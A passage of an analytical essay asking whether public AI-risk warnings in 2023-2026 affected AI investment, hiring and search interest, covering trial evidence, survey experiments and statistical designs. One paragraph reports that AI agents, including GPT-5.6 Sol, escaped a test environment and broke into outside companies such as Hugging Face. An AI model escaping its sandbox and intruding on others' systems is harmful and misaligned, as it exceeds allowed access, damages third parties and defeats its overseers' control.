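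Applications would be a better measure of the warnings' influence, but no comparable count from before the warnings has turned up. Differences in advertising would also make the comparison unreliable. *How MATS Addresses Mass Movement Building Concerns* describes a wider advertising campaign for the summer 2023 round, including Twitter and a popular YouTube channel, but the campaign had not yet produced a massive influx. Even with identical advertising, two rounds of about 430 applicants would have to differ by about 13% before chance became an unlikely explanation.

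No survey seems to have asked people who joined a laboratory or a safety programme in 2023 what drew them in. MATS did ask its winter participants what they would have done without the programme. About 21%, or 13 people, said they would have worked at a technology company on something other than safety. One wrote that they would probably have become a research engineer at an AI laboratory, but admitted that this might not have been realistic. If a warning persuaded someone like this to apply to MATS, it drew them away from building AI, at least for the winter.

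Many people who train in AI safety still go on to join the AI laboratories. *Apply to MATS 9.0* reports that 80% of participants who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among their employers. Their work may make models safer, more useful or both, as the safety researchers behind ChatGPT's forerunners found. A surge in safety applicants after March 2023 would be good evidence that the warnings influenced people. To show that the warnings also sped up development, a researcher would have to find out how many of those applicants got places, where they went afterwards and whether their work made models more capable sooner than would have happened without them.

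### The smallest effect that monthly postings could reveal

Suppose a researcher has monthly counts of AI postings for a year before the warnings and a year after. The counts follow a straight line, apart from random variation of about 5% a month, and the researcher looks for a single lasting jump. The standard error of the estimated jump is about 4%, so the estimate would have to exceed 8% to be statistically significant. If each month's variation has a correlation of 0.6 with the next month's, the threshold rises to about 11%.

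With roughly 38,000 AI job postings a month in the United States, the 8% threshold is about 3,100 extra postings a month. Lightcast's own revision of its 2023 figure was larger than 8%, lowering AI's share of postings by about an eighth, from 1.6% to 1.4%.

Even a jump well above the threshold would not show which event caused it. Monthly data cannot separate the effect of the pause letter from that of GPT-4, and a rise in June could be a late response to either.

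Job postings for generative AI grew too fast for this method to work. They grew 50% a month, or about 10% a week, so a 10% effect from advocacy would look the same as employers reacting to ChatGPT one week sooner.

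## Evidence that does not depend on 2023 dates

One way to avoid the timing problem is to look at the reasons people gave when they decided to invest. Hundreds of private emails, texts and memos became public through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the non-profit mission he had funded, and he also sued Microsoft.

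### What investors and executives wrote

The documents give more detail on the commercial motives behind Microsoft's $10 billion investment. The goal OpenAI's staff cited most often in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Mira Murati, then a vice-president at OpenAI, testified that Altman had called this target important for keeping Microsoft's investment, GeekWire reports. In mid-January 2023, Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Two weeks later, he asked how many people had subscribed. Altman replied that OpenAI had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

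In court, Nadella called Microsoft's investment in OpenAI a "one-way door", according to GeekWire. Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had to go without one. He said the return could just as easily have been zero.

Altman also cited ChatGPT as a reason for OpenAI's growing need for money. He testified that 2023 was "the beginning of the inflection" (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). After ChatGPT's release, he said, OpenAI realised it needed far more computing power, both for research and to run its models for the public.

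A competitor's product may have helped bring about ChatGPT. Willison quotes a February 2023 Forbes article reporting that OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 but changed its mind in November. By then, according to the article, its other projects had failed to catch on inside the company, and tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a rush of activity in AI. Altman's email to the board that October also shows that he wanted to release a small model before Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, did.

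None of these people gave a public warning as a reason, but that is only weak evidence that warnings didn't matter, because Microsoft's deal came before both 2023 warnings and Musk's side chose the exhibits.

The witnesses had little chance to bring up warnings either. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity during the trial. When Musk's team later asked to raise safety concerns, she warned them about contempt of court.

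The older exhibits do include a clear case of fear leading to funding. In November 2015, while planning OpenAI with Altman, Musk wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "action should follow belief". *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) also describes his wish for an alternative to DeepMind, which he thought would keep its technology to itself. Musk later gave OpenAI an estimated $38 million to $44 million. In April 2016 he told Nvidia's chief executive that he hoped he wasn't "paving the road to hell with good intentions".

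This is better evidence than Altman's later remark about Yudkowsky, because Musk was explaining his own decision in private, before anyone knew how OpenAI would turn out. It shows that fear of AI can lead someone to fund its development. But Musk was giving money to a new non-profit, which is very different from a pension fund choosing between AI companies in 2023.

OpenAI's lawyer also asked Musk why he hadn't disclosed his own AI company, xAI, when he signed the pause letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. If he was already planning xAI when he signed, as the question implied, the letter can't have given him the idea.

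Someone who gives an honest reason for a decision might have made the same decision without it. For example, if a Microsoft email from January 2023 had given ChatGPT's popularity as the reason for investing, the company might still have invested without that popularity, because the talks had begun the summer before.

Stated reasons can also leave out an earlier influence. Suppose an investor writes in a June 2023 memo that she is backing a developer because its sales are growing quickly. She took the first meeting only because a colleague had read the pause letter and thought the firm should know more about AI. Her memo is accurate, but she would not have invested without the letter. A researcher would need the colleague's emails as well as the memo to find the letter's influence.

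### Experiments with warnings

In an experiment, researchers can decide at random who sees a warning. The two groups should otherwise be alike, including in how much they have heard about GPT-4. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the warning is the likely cause.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split equally between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times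 to keep the style similar across groups.

The table shows how the answers of people who read about existential threats differed from those of the control group. The adjusted p-values correct for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested.

| Belief | Experiment and scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
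| AI can cause existential harm | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harm is likely | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
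| Immediate harm would have a large impact | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A difference of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and nobody else changing. So a few headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The headlines didn't consistently make people worry less about immediate harms, which agrees with Grunewald's weaker evidence from search data.

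The control group didn't read anything about AI, so the differences could partly come from simply thinking about AI. Comparing people who read the headlines about existential risk with those who read the ones about benefits would better test the effect of the warning itself.

The more interesting question for the argument about 2023 is whether warnings make AI seem powerful as well as dangerous. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three experiments, including the perceived power of AI, people's feelings towards it and whether they would sign a petition for responsible development, but their article focuses on beliefs about harms and benefits. They did not measure willingness to invest in AI or to work on it.

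In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) studied people who could plausibly take a job at an AI laboratory. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction.

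The respondents rated nine statements before and after reading. Beforehand, only 27% agreed with the statement that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI. If a warning raised that figure more than the WIRED article did, that would support the first step in Karnofsky's account, in which people take in the power of AI before the danger. But each text had only about 28 readers. Judging by how much the first answers varied, two groups' average answers to this statement would have to differ by about 0.6 points on the five-point scale to be statistically significant. Comparing each person's answers before and after would help, but subtle effects would still be hard to detect. None of the nine statements was about whether the respondents wanted to work on advanced AI.

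A survey at Harvard in March 2026 had a more dramatic result but a weaker design. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with a Harvard physicist and took questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

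Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time and 6 gave a lower one.

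No new model came out in the hour or so between the two surveys, so timing isn't the main problem. But the survey had no control group, and after hearing a speaker argue that AI will kill everyone, some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number, even anonymously. Soares was also one of the survey's two authors. People who go to such a talk aren't typical of the public, and 93% of the 89 agreed with the wording of the extinction statement when they arrived.

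The survey suggests that people who know less about the subject may be easier to persuade. The average estimate rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject and fell by 4 among the 10 who called themselves experts. This fits the idea that the 2023 warnings influenced people who were new to AGI more than they influenced venture capitalists in San Francisco. But newcomers may also be more likely to give the answer they think the speaker wants, and only two of the experts changed their answers.

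A direct experiment on investment wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could have each participant read either a warning or an article about something else, then give them $100 to divide between an AI fund and a general one. If people normally put an average of $30 in the AI fund, with a standard deviation of $25, a study with about 2,450 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a $2 difference. It would need fewer participants than Hoes and Gilardi's three studies had in total.

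The result might still not apply to 2023. A few hundred professional investors control most venture capital, and they may react differently from people who answer online surveys. People in a survey experiment also read the warning alone, so the experiment leaves out the effect of knowing that others have read it. An investor may buy into AI after an open letter because she expects other readers to push up prices, even if the letter didn't change her own opinion.

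### Warnings since 2023

Later warnings could also help separate the effects of advocacy from those of releases, but few came when releases were less frequent. For example, on 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. OpenAI had launched Atlas, a web browser built around ChatGPT, the day before, and Anthropic had released its Haiku 4.5 model a week before the statement.

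The next big collective warning, *Pacing the Frontier*, was published on 28 July 2026. Its 1,134 signatories were all employees of companies building advanced AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in which AI systems help to build their successors. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

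A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the models involved was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. Over the previous two months, the US government had also delayed GPT-5.6's full release, and Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. A fall in AI investment after the letter could have been a response to any of this news.

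That month, economists also issued a statement calling for stronger AI regulation, Hassabis published an essay proposing a standards body, and Nvidia and others appealed for open-source models not to be banned. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in its first 48 hours.

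Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing. Americans had turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, so many were ready to hear something bad about AI companies. He adds that attention can snowball for almost arbitrary reasons, such as an algorithm happening to show a post to enough people. Politicians including Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders also responded within about two days, which would have brought in more viewers.

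View counts indicate how far a warning spread, though one person can account for several views. They don't show whether the warning changed anyone's interest in AI. None of these news reports compares funding or searches before and after the July or September warning.

| Warning | AI news nearby | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, in the press on 29 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 15 days |
| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | Nvidia's sales forecast | 6 days |
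| Leike's post, 17 May 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o model | 4 days |
| Superintelligence statement, 22 October 2025 | OpenAI's Atlas browser | 1 day |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July 2026 | OpenAI's disclosure of the breach | 7 days |
| Coxon's post, September 2026 | Backlash against data centres | Ongoing |

### Combining many warnings

No warning in the table can be studied cleanly by itself, but the gaps differ, and a researcher could use that by analysing all the warnings together. A simple model for weekly searches is:

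Yₜ = a₀Rₜ + a₁Rₜ₋₁ + a₂Rₜ₋₂ + … + b₀Wₜ + b₁Wₜ₋₁ + … + eₜ

Y is how far searches are above their normal level in week t. R is 1 in a week with a major release and 0 otherwise, and W is defined the same way for warnings. The a's are the effects of a release in the week it comes out, one week later and so on. The b's are the corresponding effects of a warning, and e is random variation.

Releases with no warning nearby show how much a release alone raises searches in each week that follows. Suppose the increase is usually 10 points in the first week, 6 in the second and 3 in the third. If a warning comes in the third week after another release, and searches that week are 7 points above normal, the release accounts for 3 of those points, which leaves 4 for the warning. If another warning comes in the second week after a release, and searches are 10 points above normal, subtracting the release's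 6 points also leaves 4.

The most serious problem in the 2023 data is that GPT-4's effect could have followed any path over time. Comparing it with other releases addresses this by showing what path to expect. The method would fail if a warning came exactly two weeks after every release, because no release would then show what happens in the third week without a warning.

It also depends on the releases being similar. Warnings tend to follow alarming releases, which may hold the public's attention for longer. If the release before the first warning would have raised searches by 7 points in its third week anyway, the warning had no effect, and the model wrongly attributes 4 points to it. Adjusting for the size of each release's first-week response would help with releases that were bigger, but not with ones whose effects lasted longer.

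Some events don't fit either category. Axios reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a global mechanism to pause AI development and, in the same disclosure, said Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. An investor could take that as a warning or as excellent news about the product. OpenAI's disclosure of the breach was similar, since agents that can break into other companies are both dangerous and very capable. Coding these events as warnings would credit advocacy with investors' reactions to the technology itself.

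A researcher would also have to choose the list of warnings before looking at the search data. Otherwise famous warnings are likely to dominate the list, and some of them are famous because they came when interest in AI was already rising. Sharma's post belongs on the list as much as Coxon's does.

If Coxon's post had spread further than Sharma's purely by luck, comparing the weeks after each would be a bit like a randomised experiment with a large and a small dose. But luck is unlikely to be the only reason, given the backlash against data centres.

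The fewer warnings there are to study, the larger their average effect must be for the method to detect it. If the estimate from a single warning has a standard error of 4 points, five warnings would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 5 points. For the same chance of detecting a 2-point effect, a researcher would need about 32 warnings. Lichtenberg counts at least five notable resignations and mass statements from the leading laboratories since 2023, so reaching 32 would require including many less prominent warnings.

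Funding would be much harder to study than searches. If deals take one to seven months, the effects of each release or warning overlap with those of several others. The model could separate them in principle, but it would have to estimate many more a's and b's from the same few years. The pooled design is therefore most promising for attention, where the 2023 records were already strongest.

Even a precise estimate of how later warnings affected investment might not apply to 2023. By 2026 most investors had used AI products and heard many warnings, so they would learn less about AI's power from another one. Regulation was also a more concrete risk. In 2023 investors could only guess whether governments would restrict a model, but by July 2026 American officials had recently restricted one. Both changes make a warning more likely to deter investment in 2026 than in 2023, so averaging the two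 years could hide a positive effect in 2023 and a negative effect in 2026.

A researcher could let the effect of warnings differ from year to year. Later model releases would still help to show how GPT-4 might have affected searches without the pause letter. But the estimate of the warnings' effect in 2023 would come only from that year's warnings, which are the pause letter, the extinction statement and a few others such as Hinton's departure from Google.
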